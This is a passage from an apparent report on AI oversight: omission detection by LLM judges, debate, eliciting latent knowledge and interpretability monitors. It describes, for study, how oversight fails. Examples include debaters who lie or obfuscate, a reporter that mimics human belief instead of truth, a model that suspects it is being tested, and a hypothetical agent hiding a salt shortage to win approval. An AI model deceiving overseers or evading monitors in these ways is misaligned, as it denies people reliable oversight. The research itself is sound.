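To measure the difference directly, Chen and colleagues gave models answer keys listing the words that fit a definition. They added two wrong words to some keys, deleted two correct words from others, and left the rest alone. The reviewing model could remove or add words, but it wasn't told which kind of key it had.

| Reviewing model | Planted wrong words it removed | Deleted words it restored | Words it added to a complete key, on average |
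|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught wrong words six to seven times as often as missing ones. The largest model restored more of the missing words but also added far more words to keys that needed none.

The dictionary behind these keys leaves out some synonyms, so the researchers also ran a version in which the correct answers were indisputable. They showed GPT-5.1, a stronger model, 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", along with a key. To find an omission, it only had to scan the 15 words. It caught 94% of planted wrong inclusions, and removed words from 64% of the keys that had no errors. A reviewer that often adds words will sometimes add the right one, so its catch rate for omissions has to be compared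 with its false alarm rate. GPT-5.1 caught 64% of planted omissions and added words to 54% of the keys that had no errors, a difference that could be due to chance.

The models' omissions don't come from misunderstanding the rule. On similar word lists, three Qwen models had F1 scores between 0.26 and 0.48 when asked to list every word that fitted. F1 combines the share of listed words that are right with the share of right words that are listed, and 1 is perfect. When the same models wrote short programs to apply the rule, the programs' selections scored between 0.98 and 1.00. Letting a model reason before it answers can also raise its score for listing the words. GPT-5.1's rose from 0.67 to 0.98.

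An overseer who can state a rule should therefore have a program apply it. For example, a program can easily check all 200 streets against the rule "Salt every street with a reported leak." But the prompt in these experiments contained the rule, so the models only had to restate it, and no short rule covers everything an agent's plan should have considered. When the models had to work out from a description how a program should behave, and write tests for it, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 a good deal but didn't help GPT-5.1 at all.

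In tests by Chen and colleagues, asking a model for more suggestions and then having it filter them produced lists no better overall than a single attempt. Each model attempted a list ten times, then judged every candidate in the pooled results. The ten attempts together contained at most 55% of the correct members, and the models judged their own doubtful suggestions poorly.

### Missing lines and placeholders

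Models can miss an omission even when given the complete original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2 out of 100. No model scored above 40 on the code changes.

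Insertions were far easier to detect than deletions. When the researchers added lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code. Models were worse at detecting deletions when fewer lines were missing. This is a bad sign for overseers, who are often looking for a single gap in an otherwise fine document.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which most language models relate one part of a text to another. For each piece of text, the model computes a "query", compares it with a "key" for each of the other pieces it can draw on, and takes more information from the pieces whose keys match best. A query can match the key of an inserted line, but a deleted line has no key to match.

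In a test of this explanation, adding a marker that read "missing line" at each deletion raised scores by 35.7% on average. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look.

The top four places on the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* belong to two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each tested with and without reasoning. Current models may do considerably better.

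An ordinary file-comparison program would find every missing line, so this job doesn't require a language model. The placeholder result is more useful, because a reviewer can't mark a gap without already knowing where it is, but whoever designs a form can provide blanks in advance. The "Stands for" box on a model card and the slots marked "unknown" that Litvak and Liu gave their assistants both turn an omission into text that a person or a model can respond to.

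### Eight ways of judging a clinical note

Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Unlike most documents, these notes can be compared with a complete original, the transcript of the consultation. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors. Because checking every note by hand is expensive, companies often use a second model, called an AI judge, to read the transcript and the note and flag problems.

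In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges notice omissions. They work for a company that sells evaluation tools and recommend a set-up they designed, but they have released their test notes, their prompts and the results on those notes.

The researchers first needed notes with a known gap. They couldn't use the notes clinicians had written for the same consultations as a standard, because all 98 that they checked differed from the transcript in at least one material way. They therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, had further model calls audit the list, and repaired each note until it matched. They then made 500 pairs, each of a repaired note and a copy with one flaw. The copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had something added or altered in the other 202.

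The eight judge designs came from three choices. The judge checked either accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness, gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and answered either once or eight times with the answers combined. The main measure, discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed copy below the intact one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5.

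The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Doctors may have less of this weakness, since in one earlier study they caught omissions about as often as other errors.

These figures overstate how well the judges would do in practice, where a judge sees one note and has no intact copy to compare it with. The two designs that caught the most incomplete notes caught 40% to 42% of them, but also flagged 32% of the complete ones. The best of the designs that gave scores caught 8.3% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the complete ones, which is hardly better than flagging notes at random.

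Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy and varied three of them to make the eight designs. They counted a judge as usable only if it flagged at most 10% of complete notes and a clearly larger share of incomplete ones.

| Remedy | Change in discrimination on omissions | What happened to the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | +0.05 on average | The judge caught more omissions and raised more false alarms |
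| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | +0.05 on average | The judge raised fewer flags of both kinds |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | +0.04 on average | Both rates changed little |
| Tell the judge to report omissions | +0.05 | The catch rate rose from 13% to 26%, with false alarms at 12% |
| Have an optimiser rewrite the prompt | −0.02 and +0.00 in two attempts | Neither attempt clearly helped on new notes |

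The fourth row comes from a judge that the company was already using. Its prompt included the words "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line didn't help, and the judge improved only when the researchers told it to look for omissions.

These results came from one family of GPT models, which answered without reasoning first. A Gemini model was also worse at catching omissions than errors, but one of its two designs caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. Letting the GPT judge reason raised one design's discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A better model or more reasoning therefore helps, but in these tests omissions remained harder to detect than errors.

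### List the facts, then check each one

The approach that worked best replaced the open question "Is anything missing?" with many closed ones. Fox and colleagues built it as a series of separate steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the facts that matter clinically. There were about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model call checks the list against the transcript, drops unsupported or repeated facts, and grades the others as critical, supporting or peripheral.
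3. For each fact, a judge decides whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all. A further check takes a second look at any fact that the judge called absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent, and names that fact.

The model that makes the list must not see the note, because the note could influence what it treats as important. A reviewer who reads a tidy plan first can likewise easily adopt the plan's framing.

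The closed questions help more than the list does. In a test on 151 of the pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions. It scored 0.63 when given the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, and 0.79 when asked about each fact separately, in a simpler version without the grading.

How the system combines the answers also matters, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. Intact notes scored 95.3% for coverage of the listed facts, and notes with an omission scored 92.9%. At a false alarm rate of 2.1%, setting a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% using the same answers.

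A second version does everything in one call. It uses a prompt that the prompt optimiser had produced during an early search, which tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and check the note for each. The prompt had seemed useless because the researchers hadn't let the judge reason, so it couldn't follow the instruction. With a reasoning budget, the judge gave nearly all intact notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers could treat any lower score as a flag. They ran the judge three times on each note and took the majority result.

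| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it caught | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it caught | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the overseer gets | The missing fact, its grade and a quotation from the transcript | A score below 10 |

How often a flag is right depends on how common omissions are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes have one. The separate steps would flag about 49 of those and 22 of the 800 complete notes, so about 69% of the flags would be right. The single prompt would flag about 74 incomplete notes and 50 complete ones, so about 60% would be right. A doctor could reasonably look into either kind of flag, but could act much more quickly on "check whether the note records the clindamycin allergy" than on a score of 9.

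The absence of a flag is much less informative, and gives an overseer little reason to stop looking for omissions, whichever method is used. An omission would remain in 16% of the notes that the separate steps passed and 14% of those that the single prompt passed, compared with 20% of notes before the check.

### How well the results hold up

The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, and the rules didn't carry over well to real notes. They tested the rules on 261 notes from commercial products, 87 of which had a confirmed omission. The separate steps caught 51.7% of those 87 notes but also flagged 22.4% of the remaining notes. The single prompt caught 85.1% and flagged 44.2%. If 20% of notes had an omission, only about a third of the flags from either method would be correct.

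Some of these false alarms may have been real omissions, because the earlier review that cleared the notes wasn't exhaustive. When the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold using the real notes, the prompt caught 32.2% with 5.2% false alarms. A hospital would have to reset the threshold using its own notes, and it would first need to find some that it is confident are complete.

The method also resembles the way the researchers built the test, since both begin by listing facts from the transcript, so the agreement between them could partly reflect that shared approach. Fox and colleagues point to a cruder fact-checking recipe with different prompts, which separated flawed from intact notes about as well, though its own rule flagged almost every note. A doctor also looked at ten notes on which the separate steps and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given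 which verdict, and agreed with the separate steps every time. But the doctor was the study's lead author. On the real notes, where a different review had identified the omissions, 34 of the 45 correct flags named the same missing fact as the review.

Both methods missed nearly all omissions where the note mentioned the fact elsewhere. For example, a note may leave a finding out of "Examination" but refer to it in the diagnosis. The separate steps caught none of the 57 notes like this, and the single prompt caught four. These omissions lose the least information, but a colleague who reads only the examination section would still miss the finding. Checking each section separately might help, though the researchers haven't tested it.

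A list of facts is also a poor way to find false statements. An invented symptom can appear alongside every real fact on the list, and the coverage score from the separate steps did worse on added or altered content than all eight ordinary designs. An overseer who uses the separate steps also needs an ordinary judge.

### Choosing what to list from

The town could use the same procedure on the gritting agent. A second model would read the town's emails, the water company's messages and the depot's stock records, without seeing the agent's list, and write down every fact that could affect the night's salting. A judge would then check whether the agent's list or notes accounted for each fact. If the agent had read that the Sunday market was moving to Mill Lane but kept its usual plan, the judge would flag the move. The judge would also flag a salt shortage that the agent had hidden to get its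 list approved, because the second model takes its facts from the records and doesn't rely on the agent to disclose them.

The grades should reflect whether a fact could change the decision, since good notes and good plans leave out many minor facts. When Fox and colleagues let omitted supporting facts trigger a flag as well as critical ones, the catch rate rose to 59%, but the system also flagged 36% of the complete notes.

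The second model can find an omission only if the missing fact is in its source. If a doctor never asks about allergies and the patient doesn't mention them, neither the transcript nor the list of facts will include them, so a note without them will pass the check. Similarly, if the only source is the instructions given to the agent, which are to rank streets by expected police reports, the second model will list police reports as the goal. Both its list and the agent's will leave out the footpath outside the care home.

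The overseer should therefore include sources from outside the framing. The council's road safety policy may mention pedestrians, and last winter's complaints probably mention the footpath. Records of what the town did on earlier icy nights could show other options, such as closing a street. A general checklist of targets, inputs, cases, options and surroundings can suggest where to look, but it contains no facts about this town. If nobody has reported the burst main, no document mentions it, and the only way to get it onto the list is to ask the manager, who saw the water from her car at four o'clock.

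## Debate between AI systems and reading out what a system knows

Debate rewards one AI system for naming what another left out, whereas a model that reviews another's work usually gains nothing by finding an omission. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. Another proposal of this kind, eliciting latent knowledge, tries to recover what a system knows from its internal activity, even when the system's output doesn't mention it. This approach doesn't need an opponent.

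### The holiday and the passport

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a game. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person then judges which system gave the most true and useful information. Because only one can win, each gains by exposing what the other got wrong or left out.

Their example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. The person leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time. The person may have forgotten about the passport, and neither answer mentioned it. Alice would win if the debate stopped there, but Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could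 change the person's mind.

The debaters follow a single line of argument and never list everything relevant, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. If both play well, the person can still learn from what they don't bring up, because Alice would have used a stronger objection to Bali if there had been one. A rival's silence is revealing because the rival wants to win, unlike in the unraveling argument about sellers, where silence is revealing because good sellers want to speak.

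For the gritting list, an opponent that knows about Mill Lane can win by naming it. The manager then only has to judge whether Mill Lane needs salt, which is much easier than searching 200 streets for one that should be on the list.

The game is less good at bringing out missing options. If Alice gave up on Alaska halfway through and proposed Hawaii, Bob would win, even if Hawaii suited the person best, because Bali was still a good reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues expect training to teach the systems to open with the best answer. But if two gritting agents both open by proposing an order for gritting the streets, neither can win later by proposing to close Mill Lane.

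### Why a weak judge might be enough

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers. Suppose Alice gives a false total for the primes below a million. Bob asks her for the total in each half. If the two add up to the false total, at least one is wrong, and Bob picks that half. After about 20 halvings they are arguing about one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

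In the language of complexity theory, Alice can win honestly if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

where q is the question, each x is a statement, and H is a judge that can run only quick checks. In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has a further statement, and so on until the judge agrees. With one statement and no opponent, such a judge can settle the class of problems known as NP, whose answers are easy to check. With a debate of reasonable length it can settle PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is far larger. The proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge that makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy.

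They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. When the second debater didn't have to commit to a digit, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%.

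The lying debaters that won mostly claimed that other digits were 8s or 9s. The rules let debaters reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line. Irving and colleagues think this probably explains the pattern. Letting debaters point to blank spots might have made those lies harder to defend.

### When rivals tell a naive judge everything

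Economists had studied a similar question decades earlier. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when people who have a stake in a decision and can prove what they say will bring out all the relevant facts. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need the parties to compete. Competition is generally not enough for a naive or poorly informed decision-maker, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

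Suppose the roads manager plans to order 20 tonnes of salt, believes whatever anyone proves to her, and never wonders what they left out. A salt merchant wants her to order more, and the town treasurer wants her to order less. The merchant can prove that a leak will require another 6 tonnes, and the treasurer can prove that warm air after midnight will save 3, so the right order is 23 tonnes.

| What she has seen proved | Her order | Who gains by speaking up |
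|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 tonnes | the merchant and the treasurer |
| The leak | 26 tonnes | the treasurer |
| The warm air | 17 tonnes | the merchant |
| Both | 23 tonnes | nobody |

Whenever her order is wrong, somebody has a reason to correct it, so she ends up with the right amount without being shrewd.

The two sides in the AI debate game have opposed interests, since only one can win. But that gives neither a reason to point out a gap that both answers share. If two agents' lists both leave out the footpath by the care home, either agent could mention it, but the other would reply that its rival's list has the same fault. Having one agent defend a list and the other only criticise it would work better, because a critic with no list can't have the same fault.

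The merchant and the treasurer could also prove what they said, but an AI debater's statement is only a claim unless the judge can check it. Irving and colleagues note that a debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### Two copies with the same gap

Debate needs opponents of similar strength, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. The original proposal gets this balance by running both debaters on the same model, which is a serious drawback when the goal is to find framing gaps.

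In the earlier example, an agent detected 60 gaps out of 100. An equally able opponent whose blind spots are unrelated to the agent's should detect 60% of the remaining 40, which leaves 16 that neither has noticed. A copy with the same blind spots would leave all 40. Real copies probably fall in between, because a model told to attack a plan looks for things it wouldn't look for while writing one. But an overseer who wants the opponent to find gaps has good reason to choose a different model, with different training data and access to different records.

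Shared beliefs may cause problems even when one copy points out the gap. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters persuade better when they argue for what they believe. This helps the honest side when the belief is true. If both copies believe that police reports are a good measure of injuries on ice, the copy that argues for this will have the advantage.

### Arguments too tangled to judge

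A dishonest debater can also break an argument into so many hard pieces that nobody can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors can be hopelessly slow. Alice falsely claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that some range does, but can't tell which. He picks one, Alice divides it again, and he is soon arguing about a range that really contains no factor. People ran into such arguments in early experiments with debate.

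Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with this, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

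At each stage, Alice earns a reward for correctly saying whether Bob's probabilities are too high or too low, and the reward grows with the size of the error. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one that is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice does the same at the next level, Bob is off by about 1 point. Making the argument hard to check therefore earns Alice very little. An honest Alice who can answer the subclaims does better, because whenever Bob gives a true one a low probability, Alice can say it is too low and earn the reward.

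The method comes with a proof. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing power. An honest prover can win too, but only if it can answer its own subclaims and the argument is stable. An argument is stable when small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about the whole:

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

where ε is the largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. With a 1% chance of error in each study, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 revision corrects it.

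An overseer would most like to confirm that a plan leaves out nothing important, but it is hard to make that claim stable. If Alice divides it into ten areas, an omission in any one makes the whole claim false, so ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that their method saves work over checking the full argument when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, but here the two are equal. Bob can still usefully cast doubt on a plan without naming what it lacks, but the method doesn't save work in showing that a plan is complete.

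### Judges who already have an opinion

All this assumes that the judge responds to good arguments. Irving and colleagues worried that people judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, a tendency known as belief bias. They suggested using several judges, choosing or training better ones, and working out which questions people can't judge reliably.

A judge can adopt an AI system's answer and then stick to it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People chose between two possible answers unaided, then questioned an older OpenAI model and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is like a debate without replies.

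The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who had consulted it were right 71% of the time. Each of the 192 people had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. But the overall figure implies that people also turned about 100 of the model's right answers into wrong ones.

People who read both arguments scored 73%, against 69% for the others, which is not clear evidence of an overall benefit. But they moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions the model got wrong. Overseers most need help with those questions, although there were too few of them here to affect the total much. In another study in the same paper, people did their own research online and became more confident in a model's answers, including the wrong ones.

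Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. Some of that success probably came from people answering when they knew the subject and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy is sensible, but it helps less as models come to know nearly everything their judges know. It should stay useful for longer with facts like the burst main, which the manager knows because she was there.

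How a debater presents its case can also sway the result. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write 68 debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of them, one side used a persuasive trick: early claims meant to anchor the judge, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. The 369 participants each judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), and they helped both those accusing the culprit and those accusing the innocent suspect. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but the groups were too small to confirm any of them separately.

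That figure may overstate the effect in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. They also left the opponent's statements unchanged, so the opponent couldn't tell the judge about the trick. Irving and colleagues were counting on opponents to point out such tricks. The experiment shows that people are vulnerable to these tricks within a debate, but a trained opponent might reduce the effect.

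*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported a more favourable result, that debate helped people judge claims on which many already have firm views. Debate probably does help some judges on some questions, but a developer would need much more than that to rely on it for safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how success in debate could support an argument that a system is honest, though the argument also needs assumptions about training and how the developer uses the system afterwards.

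Rewarding systems for bringing things up also has a drawback. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters who follow the rules may still disclose information they shouldn't. For instance, an agent might quote a care-home resident's medical record to prove that the footpath is dangerous.

### The diamond in the vault

Debate can reveal a gap only if one of the systems mentions it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, looked at the case where the system has the information but its output doesn't show it. Its December 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions. Another part picks a series whose forecast looks good to people.

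Some of those actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. The forecast would look perfect, but to make it, the predictor may have had to infer that the diamond would be gone. Unlike the gritting system, this predictor represents the difference between its proxy target, the camera picture, and the target of interest, a safe diamond. *Some hacky ELK ideas*, a forum post about the problem, explains that the predictor has information people lack about which signs of tampering to look for.

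The natural remedy is to train a "reporter", a second model that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters could pass that training, one that answers with what the predictor represents and one that answers with what a person watching the camera would believe.

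| What happens | What the camera shows | Reporter that translates | Reporter that imitates a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label cases like the top two correctly, and both reporters get them right. Adding cases with a photograph makes things worse if the people labelling them are fooled too, because they would mark "Yes" as correct and training would penalise the reporter that answered truthfully. More data of the same kind doesn't help. The reporter that imitates a person may even be easier to learn, since predicting what people believe about a video could be simpler than translating the predictor's internal activity. ARC considered a series of training strategies and described a way each could fail.

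Training a model to confess meets a similar obstacle, because the judge that scores the confession can reward only what it recognises as true.

The predictor's concepts may also differ from ours. A person asks about a diamond, but the predictor may represent the vault without any concept equivalent to "the diamond". Suppose the gritting system had moisture sensors in the roads and had learned a single internal quantity that rises whenever a street is wet without rain, whether from a burst main, a blocked drain or a street-cleaning lorry. If the manager asked whether a main had burst, even a perfectly honest reporter could say only that Mill Lane was wet for some reason other than rain. That answer would be enough for salting, but somebody would need to know to ask whether the street was wet for a reason other than rain.

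### Turning internal activity into text

ARC's problem is still unsolved, but developers now have tools that do some of the reporter's job. Work specifically on extracting latent knowledge is a small part of the field. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a survey of research in 2025, lists nine papers on it and 33 on how models' internal components work.

Some of the tools come from training experiments close to what ARC had in mind. An "activation oracle" is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the lists of numbers that the other model computes as it reads and writes. Researchers train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know, for example because the answer was in the text that the other model had read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised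 Explanations of LLM Activations* that this limits the training to things researchers can check. The oracle then has to generalise to things they can't check, which is where the two kinds of reporter would differ.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built a tool that doesn't need known answers. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short description in words. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both parts for an accurate copy, so the description has to carry information about the original. The measure of success is

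FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the copy) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

which is 0 if the tool always guesses the average activation and 1 if the copy is perfect. The tools in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

During this training, no person judges whether the description is right, so the training doesn't directly reward telling people what they already believe. It doesn't directly reward the truth either, because a description can be partly false and still help rebuild the numbers. The copy is also imperfect, so the description omits some of the information in the activation, and a framing gap could be in the omitted part.

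The tool has nonetheless revealed things that the models didn't say. During Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found signs that the model suspected it was being tested. It also helped explain why an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

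Some tests went beyond reading the descriptions. When Claude was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into numbers and put those numbers into the model. At a high enough strength, this changed the rhyme about half the time, so the description had captured something the model was using.

The descriptions also contain invented details. A description of a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. So a description such as "the road may be wet" is reason enough for an overseer looking for a gap to make a phone call, but one that names a particular street and cause needs checking before anyone acts on it.

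The tool's reports about a model's beliefs are harder to check, because nobody can observe those beliefs directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead tested whether the reports changed as they should. The tool more often reported that a model suspected it was being tested during tests than during real use, and did so less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This is decent evidence that the tool picks up something real, though it can't confirm any single report.

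Another Anthropic tool is the "Jacobian lens". According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from mid-2026, it shows that models do their multi-step reasoning in a small workspace of concepts they can put into words, while other processing is more automatic. If so, a gap that a model handles automatically may be harder to read out than one it has reasoned about.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. Anthropic now uses production monitors based on tools that turn a model's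 internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### What no system represents

Better tools of this kind still couldn't find the burst main in the original example, where the system has no record of it. Let Z be whether the main has burst, x everything the system has received, and h the internal activity that x produces. If x is the same whether or not the main has burst, then h is the same too, and so is any report based on h. More generally,

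I(Z; report) ≤ I(Z; x)

where I(A; B) measures how much B reveals about A. Processing can lose information about the water main but can't add any. The same goes for a debate, where x is everything that the two debaters have received between them.

A debater can still ask about a fact it doesn't have. A general-purpose language model has learned that water mains burst in cold weather, so it could point out that the list leaves out water on the road and ask whether anyone has seen any. The manager could then supply the fact. In the holiday example, Alice could have asked whether the person had a passport, even without knowing when it would arrive. The rules of the debate would need to allow such questions and let the judge answer them.

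The footpath is a better case for debate, because most language models have learned that pedestrians slip on ice, even though the gritting system's records don't include pedestrians. But the result depends on how the town tells the judge to choose between the lists. An opponent that brings up the footpath will lose if the judge has to pick the list that better predicts police reports, though it can win if the judge has to pick the one that would prevent more injuries.

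## Testing whether overseers notice what they were told

Even if the town prints its notice on every list, fills in the "Stands for" box on its card and has a second model check the agent's work, it might still not know whether the roads manager catches more gaps than before. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check. One is a checklist, and the paper gives sample items for the EU AI Act's rules on oversight, such as whether the overseer has had training on the system's limitations. An overseer could pass the whole checklist without noticing any of the gaps. The other way is to watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them when they should.

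Omissions are hard to count because finding one can mean redoing the work. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, makes this point about New York court rules on reviewing AI-assisted filings. A tester can avoid this problem by removing something on purpose, and so knowing in advance what is missing.

### The planted-gap test

1. Collect real plans or documents, and have people who know the work check that nothing important is missing.
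2. Plant a gap in some of them, preferably of a kind that has caused trouble before. Leave the others complete.
3. Randomly assign reviewers to see the documents with the disclosure or without it. Keep everything else the same, including the time allowed.
4. Have each reviewer make the decision they would make at work, name anything missing and say how confident they are.
5. Compare the two groups' catch rates, false alarm rates, decisions and confidence when wrong.

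For the gritting system, the reviewers could be roads managers from other towns. Each would get lists from past evenings, along with what a manager might have seen that day, such as a photograph of water on Mill Lane. The disclosure should describe the kind of fact the system lacks, as the town's real notice does. If it named the planted gap, the test would measure only whether the reviewers had read the disclosure. Some gaps should be of a kind the disclosure doesn't mention, because a notice about water could distract the reviewers from the footpath.

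These invented results show why the tester needs all four measures. The "gaps corrected" column gives the share of incomplete lists that the reviewer fixed, and "confidence when wrong" is the average confidence rating from reviewers who approved an incomplete list.

| What the disclosure does | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Gaps corrected | Confidence when wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
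| No disclosure | 25% | 10% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Helps people find gaps | 50% | 10% | 45% | 4.0 |
| Makes people flag more of everything | 50% | 27% | 45% | 3.5 |
| Helps people find gaps they can't act on | 50% | 10% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Only raises confidence | 25% | 10% | 20% | 5.5 |

The catch rate alone can't separate a useful disclosure from one that makes people suspicious of every list. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as a signal detection task, and the usual measure for such tasks combines the two rates:

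d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Without a disclosure, d′ is −0.67 + 1.28 = 0.61. The disclosure that helps people find gaps raises d′ to 1.28. The disclosure that makes people flag more of everything leaves d′ at 0.61, so those reviewers object more readily but are no better at telling incomplete lists from complete ones. Fox and colleagues found much the same when they told AI judges to check clinical notes for completeness.

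The decision matters because a reviewer may spot a gap and approve the list anyway. Confidence matters because someone who is unsure may make a phone call before approving. With the disclosure in the bottom row, people miss as many gaps as before but are less likely to make that call. The new display in the last of the three agent interface studies produced a similar pattern.

Choosing the gaps takes trial and error. Litvak's first attempt at planting errors in psychology papers, described in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), failed because the AI reviewers caught them too easily. Harder errors required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. In the final set of 100 errors, the best of 11 systems caught 71, and the seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. A pilot without the disclosure can identify gaps that everyone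 catches. The tester should drop these because a disclosure can't improve their detection.

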